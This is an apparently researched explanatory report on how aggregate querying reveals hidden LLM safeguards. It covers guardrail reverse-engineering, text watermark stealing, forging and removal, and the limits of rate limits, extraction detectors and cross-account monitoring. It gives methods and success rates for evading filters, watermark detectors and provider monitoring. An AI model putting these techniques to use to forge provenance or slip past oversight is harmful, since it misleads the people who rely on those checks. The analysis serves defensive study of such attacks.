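In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to copy the safety rules of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 into a surrogate. They reported a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees. But the way they trained and scored the surrogate does not support the conclusion that anyone could cheaply reproduce a commercial safety filter almost perfectly.

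The surrogate, an open model called Llama 3.1 8B, answered prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training or override its instructions. The commercial system then graded each answer from 0 to 6, and reinforcement learning adjusted the surrogate to earn higher grades.

Yao and colleagues wrote the rules that the commercial system used to grade the surrogate's answers. When a prompt was harmful, a firm refusal could earn up to 3 points, and the surrogate could earn 3 more if the system rated its answer as similar to what the system itself would have written. The grades were therefore ratings of another model's text, not observations of which requests the system's filter blocks. The surrogate learned to write answers that the commercial model rated highly, which is closer to distilling that model's preferences than to copying a filter.

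The rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics, so it does not measure filter decisions either. The surrogate mostly chose the same answers as the commercial system, but two chatbots could agree on such questions because both learned from similar human preferences. Without the untrained Llama's score on the same questionnaire, the result does not show how much of the agreement came from copying.

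Yao and colleagues also used other models to judge how toxic the answers were. The table gives the results for prompts designed to defeat safety training, where lower scores mean safer answers.

| System | Llama Guard: original | Llama Guard: copy | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |

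Llama Guard rated the ChatGPT copy eight times as toxic as the original. The scores were closer on prompts designed to override instructions, where GPT-4o rated all three copies slightly safer than the originals. Even identical average scores would not show that a copy refused the same requests as its original.

Separately, Yao and colleagues probably printed the fraction in their measure of learning progress upside down. It divides the original's improvement over the untrained model by the copy's, so a copy that had closed only half the gap would score 2 and a complete copy would score 1. Yet they treat a rise from 0.73 to 1.0 as progress.

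The study also did not separate filters from trained refusals. Its definition of a guardrail includes both, and the surrogate learned from the system as a whole. Dai and colleagues imitated the ChatGPT website by combining an OpenAI model with the moderation endpoint, because no API gave access to the whole website. If Yao and colleagues bought access only to the model, their ChatGPT surrogate may have learned nothing from the website's filter. Their experiment shows that someone can cheaply make a small model respond to hostile prompts somewhat more like a commercial one, but it does not show that anyone recovered the commercial system's rules.

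### Why 95% agreement can mislead

Even a study that compared real filter decisions could give a misleading average. Imagine 1,000 requests sent to both a filter and its surrogate, with these results:

| Type of request | Number | Same decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 850 | 848 | 99.8% |
| Clearly harmful | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Borderline | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

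The surrogate agrees with the original on 95% of all requests but on only half of the borderline ones, which show where the threshold lies. A surrogate can also score a high average without learning anything. If the original blocks 50 of the 1,000 requests, a program that allows everything agrees with it 95% of the time. In Dai and colleagues' test, where refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, such a program would have scored at least 96%.

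Randomness makes agreement on borderline prompts even harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused the page on anti-abortion movements 75% of the time. Even a perfect copy would therefore match the original's decision only 62.5% of the time, because two independent attempts would both be refused 56.25% of the time and both be answered 6.25% of the time.

Yao and colleagues tested whether their surrogates could distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The surrogates classified 84% to 90% of the prompts correctly, but missed 15% to 27% of the malicious ones. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, these figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, because a surrogate could classify the prompts correctly and still disagree with the original about which ones to block.

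### Outside audits and misuse

Auditors can discover restrictions that a provider has not disclosed without making an exact copy of its filter. Rager and colleagues tested R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese political censorship. The full-precision model discussed the sensitive topics, but a compressed 8-bit version refused ten groups of them. Perplexity's API behaved like the compressed version, and one of the company's engineers confirmed that it was running that version. The audit revealed a fault that Perplexity had missed when it tested the full-precision model during development. The company fixed the fault only in April 2025.

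AI Watchman also found that refusals on political topics differ between models and change over time. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, an increase of only two pages, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill restricting abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced a change in its treatment of abortion. The timing does not prove that politics caused either increase.

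A model's explanation for a refusal may not help. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Audits that count only refusals can also miss subtler restrictions. In a test with restricted books, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found refusals in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common. Noels and colleagues found that Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese politicians but often left out facts that most other models mentioned. Its answers were also shorter, which may explain some of the omissions.

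The same methods can help attackers. Yang and colleagues point out that someone who identifies an open filter can study a copy of it, which makes attacks more effective. With an accurate surrogate, an attacker could practise outside the provider's monitoring. A list of refused topics is less useful to an attacker because it does not reveal how the system recognises them. Publishing audit methods also lets developers train their models to pass the audits. Rager and colleagues acknowledged this risk but published anyway, arguing that public awareness mattered more and that other researchers had already described the prefilling technique.

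## Watermark rules and keys

A text watermark affects the choice of words in nearly all of a model's answers, whereas a safety filter changes or blocks a small share of them. The watermark leaves a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but anyone with the provider's secret key can detect. Several providers adopted watermarks in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires them to make generated text identifiable by machine. The general methods are public, so a watermark's security depends on keeping the key and the word preferences it produces secret.

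### Counting favoured words

Much of the research builds on the scheme proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, the system combines the key with the preceding token, or the last few, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator divides the vocabulary into favoured "green" tokens and the remaining "red" ones. The system then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same division.

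Suppose the airline's chatbot has written "Bicycles are", and the next word could be "allowed", "permitted" or "accepted", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. If only "permitted" is green and δ is 2, the probability of "permitted" rises from 0.245 to 0.705. The watermark has much less effect when the model is nearly certain. A red token's probability would fall only from 0.99 to 0.93 even if every alternative were green.

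The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the division at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green each time, the detection statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, a person who writes 200 tokens without knowing the rule will use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.07. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as watermarked if z is above 4. That takes at least 129 green tokens, which should happen by chance about three times in 100,000. Their watermarked passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, so a typical z was 59.5 / 7.07, or 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages. It mostly missed predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

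Commercial watermarks avoid pushing the model towards particular words overall. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which belongs to a family that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token v a number r_v between 0 and 1. If p_v is the token's probability, the system picks the token with the largest value of

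r_v^(1/p_v)

Each token still appears with its original probability when averaged over all keys, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. The detector sums −ln(1 − r) over the text. Unwatermarked text averages 1 per token, so 200 tokens score about 200. Watermarked text scores higher. SynthID-Text instead chooses each token through a series of tournaments between candidate tokens.

### Why collected outputs reveal the rule

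A fixed key favours the same words whenever the same context recurs. In the airline example, "permitted" would follow "Bicycles are" about 70% of the time instead of 25%. One answer would not show this, but someone with thousands could compare them with ordinary text and infer that the watermark favours "permitted" in that position. They would then know part of the rule, but not the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out this weakness when they proposed the scheme.

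Aaronson's approach preserves the original probabilities only on average over many keys. While a service uses one key, the same context still produces the same token preferences.

Longer contexts make the rule harder to infer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible one-token contexts and 125 trillion three-token contexts, most of which an outsider would never see twice. But in one widely recommended three-token scheme, each division of the vocabulary depends on only part of the context, so some preferences recur more often than the full contexts do.

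### Forging and removal

Forging a watermark means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. A forger could make a company appear responsible for abusive text, and if forgeries became common, a positive result would be weak evidence that the model wrote the text. Removing a watermark means rewriting the text so that it keeps its meaning but the detector no longer flags it, which could hide plagiarism or automated spam.

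Ordinary paraphrasing can weaken a watermark without any knowledge of its secret rule, but forging the watermark on new text usually requires at least an approximation of that rule. A forger who doesn't know the rule can instead change a few words of text that is already watermarked, so that it means something else. A study for the European Commission (2026) found that watermarks that survive heavy editing are vulnerable to this kind of forgery.

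Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that one inferred rule could be used both to forge a watermark and to remove it. They watermarked Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. Without access to a detector, they forged texts that were of acceptable quality and passed as watermarked more than 80% of the time on average, at a threshold that would flag only one ordinary text in 1,000. The forgeries included harmful answers of a kind the watermarked model refused to write.

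Jovanović and colleagues tested removal on texts of about 1,000 tokens. An existing paraphrasing program almost never removed the recommended scheme's watermark on its own, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when guided by the inferred rule. They knew of no company that was watermarking text at the time, so they presented the results as a warning about the designs.

### The adaptive study of April 2026

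Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, used a method that does not assume which preceding tokens matter. They collected 10,000 watermarked texts from each of two open models, OPT-2.7B and Llama 3 8B, under each of three schemes. The table shows how many texts the detector flagged as watermarked at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. The ranges cover both models and two sets of prompts.

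| Scheme | Original watermarked text | After ordinary paraphrasing | After paraphrasing guided by the inferred rule | Forged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 100% | 5–27% | 2–3% | 36–48% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 7–19% | 1–4% | 4–13% |
| Unbiased | 97–100% | 3–7% | 0–1% | 18–20% |

Removal was nearly complete, since the detector would flag about 1% of texts with no watermark. But ordinary paraphrasing already removed most watermarks, so the inferred rule made only a modest difference. Forging was much less successful, especially against SynthID-Text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method noticeably damages text quality.

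When the 2024 method was tested under the same conditions, its forgeries passed as watermarked only 6% to 19% of the time on the Kirchenbauer scheme. The 2024 study used more collected answers, different models and longer forged texts, so success rates from one setup are a poor guide to those in another.

### What is known about deployed watermarks

Google watermarks Gemini's text, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarked models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers opt in.

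People can remove these watermarks without learning any secret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives, and that this falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that is supposed to remove it. The tool does not need to know the watermark's rule, because it cleans up the characters and then has a commercial model paraphrase the text (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*).

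Neither Jovanović and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues inferred a deployed watermark's rule or forged a deployed watermark. Zhang and colleagues got their SynthID-Text results from a public implementation on small models, and Claude or Gemini may use different settings. An outsider who forged Claude's watermark would have trouble confirming that the forgery worked, because Anthropic restricts access to its detector.

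### Should detectors be public?

Anthropic currently offers its detector to selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that access to OpenAI's detector will start with researchers. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson complains that Google's restrictions have made its watermark of little use to academics checking whether students used AI to cheat.

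With a public detector, anyone could check a text without the provider's permission. Websites could combine several companies' detectors, and people could check whether an AI agent had written an email they received. But a public detector would also let attackers test their changes. Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much this would help attackers against the Kirchenbauer and Aaronson schemes, each with one key and with two. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the detector.

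| What the attacker can see | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of words | Forging by rephrasing | Forging by editing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 2–34% | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| A yes-or-no result | 81–99% | 2–40% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

A yes-or-no watermark detector reveals little. Someone removing a watermark can use it to check when to stop, but someone forging one succeeds at close to the rate expected by chance. Scores for individual tokens make forging practical. An overall p-value (the probability that unwatermarked text would score as high) reveals almost as much, because small changes in it show each token's contribution. There is therefore a strong case for keeping detailed scores secret, but only a weak one for withholding a yes-or-no result.

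Milis and colleagues also propose a way to publish part of the detector. The system uses one of two keys, chosen at random, for each token. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. If S_pub and S_priv are the scores under the two keys, the provider can test for tampering with

T = S_pub − S_priv

The two scores should be about equal in untouched text. Someone guided by the public detector mainly changes S_pub, so T becomes strongly negative if they remove the watermark and strongly positive if they forge it.

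This works less well against attackers who know about the test and limit their changes. In the most successful forging attack, 99.9% of texts fooled the public detector and 44.7% also passed both of the provider's private tests. The split therefore protects the provider, who could expose just over half of these forgeries, better than it protects the public. But the attack needs a detector that returns at least a p-value, not just a yes or no. Running two tests doubles the rate of false alarms on unwatermarked text, from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

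Publishing one of the two keys still reveals half of the rule for generating the watermark. Cryptographic designs completely separate embedding the watermark from checking it. The provider embeds a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with a public key that does not help them forge one. Milis and colleagues consider these designs impractical so far, because some work only if an unbroken stretch of text survives and others are too hard to construct. Another design trains separate neural networks to add and detect the watermark, so that releasing the detector does not reveal how to add the watermark.

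### Changing and combining keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest keeping several keys and choosing one at random for each answer. If every token is green under half of the keys, the preferences cancel out when someone averages many answers. The detector then has to test every key, which makes a false alarm more likely. With ten keys, keeping the overall false-alarm rate unchanged would raise the threshold only slightly, from 129 green tokens in 200 to 132. However, Jovanović and colleagues report that they could still forge a watermark when the server used multiple keys.

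Mixing keys within an answer weakens the watermark more, because each key then marks only some of the tokens. When Milis and colleagues used two keys on the Kirchenbauer scheme, the success rate of forging by rephrasing with full token scores fell from 79% to 39%. But blind edits to 10% of the words removed the watermark 34% of the time, up from 9%. Milis and colleagues also describe a proposal to expose forgeries with multiple keys. Genuine text should match only one, while a forgery based on many collected answers may match several.

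A provider could also replace its key regularly, which would limit how much text anyone could collect under one rule. This is an advantage over secrets such as a model's width, which a provider cannot change after a leak without changing the model. But the provider would have to keep testing for old keys to recognise old text, and someone who had inferred an old rule could still forge text that seemed to date from when the rule was in use.

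Using more preceding tokens is another defence. Milis and colleagues, working from collected text alone, forged watermarks on most texts with a two-token context but on at most 3% with a three-token one. But each edit then weakens the watermark more. With a context of five tokens, changing one word also changes the division for the next five, which turns an average of 2.5 more tokens red in a fully green passage. Jovanović and colleagues found that a scheme that always used all three preceding tokens was harder to forge than the recommended scheme, but ordinary paraphrasing removed its watermark 71% to 92% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the recommended scheme.

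## What limits on querying can prevent

Researchers collected at least 10,000 answers to infer a watermark's rule, and sent up to two million queries to measure the width of OpenAI's ada model. Both are examples of aggregate querying, which combines many individually harmless queries, possibly from many accounts, to learn what no single query reveals.

### How small samples add up

Suppose the airline's chatbot offers a voucher in one out of ten replies to a certain complaint, and a competitor wants to measure that rate. If p is the true probability and n is the number of replies, the standard error (the typical size of the mistake in the estimate) is

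SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.1, a standard error of 0.01 requires 0.09 / 0.0001 = 900 replies. A hundred accounts could collect them with nine requests each. Nine replies alone are almost useless, because their standard error is 0.1, as large as the probability itself, and 39% of the accounts would receive no reply with a voucher. Pooled, however, the 900 replies are as informative as 900 from one account. A limit on each account therefore affects how many accounts the competitor needs but doesn't limit how much it can learn. Halving the error does, however, take four times as many replies.

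Averaging repeated responses only reduces errors that are independent of one another. Suppose a provider adds random noise to a logit whose true value is 2. If the noise is new each time and has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 responses has a standard error of 0.05. But the provider could calculate the noise from the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same error. If that error is 0.4, every response gives 2.4, and so does the average, however many accounts send the prompt.

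Noise that is fixed for each prompt gives less protection to a secret that affects many prompts. The errors differ from prompt to prompt, so they tend to cancel in an average over many prompts, such as a filter's average score for questions on one topic.

### Noise and restricted options

In a preliminary experiment, Carlini and colleagues added fixed noise to logits from GPT-2, ada and babbage. More noise made the extracted output layer less accurate, but it would also make the logits less useful to honest customers.

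*D-ADD* (2025) concludes that adding noise to a model's scores gives almost no protection against copying methods that use only the top answer, if the noise leaves that answer unchanged. Simpler defences, such as rounding the scores or returning only the highest ones, have had mixed results. In *ES Attack* (2020), which copies image classifiers using artificial images, rounding lowered the copy's accuracy on one set of small photographs only from 80.8% to 80.3%, while returning only the highest scores lowered it to 69.6%. On handwritten digits, the copy was more accurate with either defence than with none.

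When an API forbids a combination of options, the restriction applies to every request, so an attacker can't avoid it by using more accounts. But more accounts can supply the extra queries that a slower method needs. This is why extraction became more expensive but remained possible after OpenAI stopped letting users combine logit bias with logprobs. The restriction also prevents honest developers from using the two options together. Carlini and colleagues say that other settings, such as unrestricted temperature and top-k, could also leak logits over a series of queries. They expect that hiding logits completely will be difficult in the long run, partly because customers want them.

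### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period, which can make slow methods impractical for one customer. But a hundred accounts, each allowed 1,000 requests a second, could finish NightVision's eight months of queries in just over two days for the same total cost.

Carlini and colleagues considered a more specific limit on how often anyone could use logit bias with the same prompt. Their method needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model has dimensions. If each response reveals five logits, a cap of T queries reveals at most 5T of them, and someone with only 5T logits per prompt cannot tell a model 5T wide from a wider one. (The paper describes such a cap as hiding widths up to this value, but by its own rank argument the cap hides the larger ones.)

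The cap must not depend on the model's width, or customers could infer the width from it. Suppose a provider protected a model 4,096 wide by allowing 819 such queries per prompt. A customer could count requests until one failed, then multiply 819 by five to get 4,095. The provider could instead set the same low cap for all its models. A cap of 200 would hide any width of 1,000 or more, but it would also block developers who had a legitimate reason to try more biases on one prompt.

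Even this cap would fail if it applied to each account separately, because five accounts could send 1,000 queries about the same prompt. Carlini and colleagues point out that, to prevent this, the provider would have to keep a shared record of all users' queries, which would create serious privacy risks.

### Detecting extraction from one account

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early general method for detecting model extraction. For each new query, the method measures its distance from the same customer's most similar earlier query that received the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction methods of the time generated artificial inputs at controlled distances, which produced spikes in the distribution instead. After about 100 queries, PRADA starts checking how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm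 if the fit falls below a threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected all three attacks in the test after 120 to 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. On a classifier of traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms detected three attacks but missed a fourth. A stricter threshold detected the fourth after 440 queries, but it often raised false alarms on series of photographs of the same sign from decreasing distances, which a self-driving car would send as it approached a sign.

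PRADA tests each customer's queries separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can avoid it, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge. In the voucher example, no account would come near the 100 queries at which the test begins. Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker with one account could hide by adding three to ten dummy queries for every useful one, though suitable dummy queries were difficult to generate.

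PRADA did less well in later tests, even against a single account. In *ES Attack*, it flagged none of 300,000 artificial images and responded too slowly for commercial use. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA barely reacts when someone mixes in natural photographs from a different collection, even at a ratio of 30%.

Other defences store past queries to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Finding one usually takes many similar queries, so these defences reject queries that are too close to an earlier one, or ban the account. One such defence, Blacklight, compares each query with those of all customers and had stopped every attack in its designers' tests. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then tested four of these defences against attacks that adapt to them. Adapting raised the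 attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%, because each rejection reveals something about which queries count as too similar. Modified versions of the defences did little better.

These results do not transfer directly to extraction, which does not always require similar queries, but Carlini and colleagues cite them as a reason to doubt existing detectors. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how many attacks defences of this type can detect at a given rate of false alarms. A provider can therefore trade missed attacks against blocked customers, but cannot eliminate both by tuning the defence.

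### Detecting campaigns across accounts

Traffic from many accounts can look unusual as a whole even when each account looks normal. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, represent each query's meaning with an embedding model. They then compare a batch of 1,500 queries with past ordinary traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

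MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within ordinary traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the batch resembles ordinary traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.4. The table shows how often this detector and a version of PRADA adapted to text raised an alarm.

| Extraction queries in the batch | MMD detector | Adapted PRADA |
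|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Most of the ordinary queries in these tests came from datasets built for particular tasks, such as judging film reviews, which probably made the extraction queries easier to detect. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the same measure on real chatbot conversations. It raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although Khilar had set it for a false alarm rate of 1%, and it detected an extraction campaign built from a public mathematics dataset in only 60% of weeks.

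Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts whose questions are unusual when taken together. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that sent about as many questions as ordinary users. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, three versions caught the mathematics campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none. When real users' questions made up half of each account's traffic, only one of the three versions still worked, catching the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks.

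Honest users also act alike, for example when students share a homework deadline or a company runs the same script from several accounts. In about 80% of weeks, one of Khilar's detectors flagged a benchmark test run from three or ten accounts, which is as often as it flagged distillation.

Better tuning can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like a campaign in one week out of five, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. The detector can then flag that behaviour at most 5% of the time (0.01 / 0.2), so it will miss at least 95% of campaigns that behave the same way.

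Real campaigns would also be harder to find than the simulated ones, which made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests. A real campaign using 50 accounts among 100,000 customers would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms low and reliably caught campaigns. Detectors that learn from recent traffic can also learn the wrong baseline. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used for calibration, the detection rate of the most robust version fell from 98% to 32%.

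Campaigns that escaped detection gained less. Training a small model on 3,000 questions and answers from the conspicuous mathematics campaign raised its score on a mathematics test by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. Khilar measured this on one small model and one test. A shortage of useful questions that looked like they came from real users limited the gain. Resellers don't have this shortage because they forward real customers' questions. Khilar cites a campaign reported by Anthropic in which 5,380 accounts relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about six per account per day.

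*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that effective defence of safety filters probably requires similar monitoring, with batches of queries examined as well as single exchanges.

Once a provider has identified a few accounts in a group, the timing of requests can help it find the others. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the software that decides which account sends each request. If eight programs share 40 accounts and each waits for an answer before continuing, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and that number stays much steadier than it would among 40 independent users. Starting from 20% of a group's accounts, the method ranked a randomly chosen remaining member above an unrelated account 92% to 100% of the time, within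 20 minutes.

A legitimate company that divides its work among several accounts produces the same pattern, so timing can show that accounts share software but not why they share it. Some ways of assigning requests leave no such pattern. Khilar also inserted artificial campaigns into logs from a real service, and searches without a starting list failed to find them.

### Identity checks and the defences in use

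Most limits on individual accounts fail because new accounts are easy to open. If every account required a different verified person or company, the competitor in the voucher example would have to recruit a hundred people or companies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which were the most common routes for fraud. Stricter checks delay honest applicants and require them to disclose more about themselves.

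Identity checks are less effective against resellers, because the provider may verify the account holder without knowing who is sending the questions. Anthropic found that resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes the main measures. A classifier blocks attempts to extract hidden reasoning, accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits, and API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit Claude's earlier context on certain models. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack's start.

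These measures also affect honest customers. Some developers have to update their software, and the charge for blocked requests applies even when the block is a mistake. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, if one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught every attempt, about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic, which suggests that a provider has a financial reason to do less to stop distillation.

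The 90% to 99% estimate is Anthropic's own, and it cannot include data taken by campaigns Anthropic has not recognised. The estimate is compatible with Khilar's negative results on small campaigns. Requests to reveal hidden reasoning are easier to recognise than ordinary questions, and Anthropic can also use payment and network records, which Khilar assumed the attackers had disguised.

### The privacy cost of pooled records

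Carlini and colleagues' rate limit would need a record shared across customers, which can itself leak information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with filters that reject an image if any customer has recently submitted a similar one. Anyone can submit an image and learn from a rejection that somebody else has already sent it. Keeping a separate record for each customer prevents this leak but makes the filter useless against an attacker with many accounts.

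The leak depends on a visible rejection, so a provider could avoid it by alerting only its own staff. The provider would still have to store and compare every customer's queries, which may include confidential documents or medical questions.

One provider's records may also be incomplete, because resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators of distillation with cloud providers, other AI developers and government authorities. This exposes far less about honest customers than sharing their queries would, but it helps only after someone has recognised a campaign.

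## Which safeguards depend on secrecy

Providers can detect some extraction campaigns but may miss small ones that resemble ordinary traffic. In those cases, a safeguard's value depends on how much protection it still provides after an outsider has learned the secret.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher system. One was that the system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

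The key is also secret, but people can replace it. MDWiki's *Auguste Kerckhoffs* lists a key that can be memorised and easily changed as another of the six requirements. An army can replace a leaked key the same day, but if it relies on the secret design of its cipher machines, a leak means replacing every machine. Designers who follow the principle assume that the enemy knows the design, but they do not have to publish it.

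A computer also picks modern keys at random from too many possibilities to guess, and a good cipher does not reveal its key even to someone who chooses the messages and sees a huge number of them encrypted. Most hidden facts about language models lack both protections. A model's width is almost always a multiple of 128, which leaves few candidates, and a system prompt is useful only because it changes the answers, so the answers can reveal information about it. A text watermark does have a random, replaceable key, but it works by using that key to make some word choices more likely, so enough text can reveal which ones.

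### From many queries to a failed safeguard

The argument that aggregate querying can defeat a safeguard has five premises:

1. The safeguard protects only while some fact stays unknown.
2. The system's outputs depend on that fact.
3. Enough queries reveal the fact accurately enough to be useful.
4. The provider cannot stop those queries, or change the fact, in time.
5. Knowing the fact removes the protection.

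An airline could easily build a safeguard that meets all five conditions. Suppose its chatbot pays claims for damaged luggage below a hidden threshold without asking for a receipt. The response to each claim shows whether the threshold is higher or lower than the sum requested. If the threshold is one of 1,024 possible whole-pound amounts, ten claims are enough to find it, because each response halves the remaining range. Ten passengers could make one claim each. Unless the airline notices, fraudsters can then claim just under the threshold.

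The first premise, read strictly, implies the last. Separating them is still useful because what a designer relies on may differ from what an attacker can do with the approximate information that queries provide. The safeguard fails if all five premises are true, but it may still fail for another reason if one is false.

### Where the argument can break down

Secrecy is often only one layer of protection. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, criticise relying on secrecy as the main defence, but accept that hiding the workings of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. Some safeguards, such as refusing to help build weapons, are widely known and do not rely on secrecy at all. Outsiders usually can't tell how much a provider relies on secrecy, because providers rarely explain how well a safeguard would work if they published its details.

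A safeguard that blocks or changes answers leaves evidence in those answers, but one that only alerts the provider's staff may not. The provider could answer a suspicious request normally and investigate the account afterward. The user would then learn nothing about the detection rule from the reply, and could not tell from a ban several days later which request had caused it. This works only where a single answer can do little harm.

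More queries reduce random error, but they cannot distinguish between possibilities that produce the same outputs, such as differently worded system prompts with the same effect. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Forging a watermark takes only a rough idea of which words the watermark makes more likely, while finding gaps in a filter requires knowing how it handles borderline requests. A surrogate that agrees with the filter on most requests may still do badly on those.

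A provider can also change a secret before anyone has learned enough about it. An attacker who needs 10,000 watermarked texts and can collect 500 a day would take 20 days, so a provider that replaced its key every week would limit the attacker to 3,500 texts per key. An attacker with more accounts can collect faster. The new secret also has to be unrelated to the old one. If the airline moved its receipt threshold from £200 to £210, a fraudster who knew the old figure would need only a few more claims to find the new one.

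Knowing a rule may not help anyone break it. A passenger who knows that the airline weighs every bag still cannot check in an overweight one. Knowledge helps someone get around a safeguard when it reveals which cases go unchecked, such as luggage claims just below the threshold for review.

### Architecture and trade secrets

No one has shown that learning a model's width affects safety, although OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld GPT-4's architecture. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequence of recovering the output layer.

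The provider loses a trade secret. A competitor learns something about the design, and customers can better guess what the model costs to run. Hall and colleagues report that technology companies have long cited intellectual property and innovation to argue against openness in computer security. In their view, security practice became more open anyway without crippling the industry.

Losing a trade secret could still reduce safety if it helped competitors build copies without the original's safeguards. But distillation does not require any details of the architecture, so hiding them does little to prevent it.

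### Safety rules in system prompts

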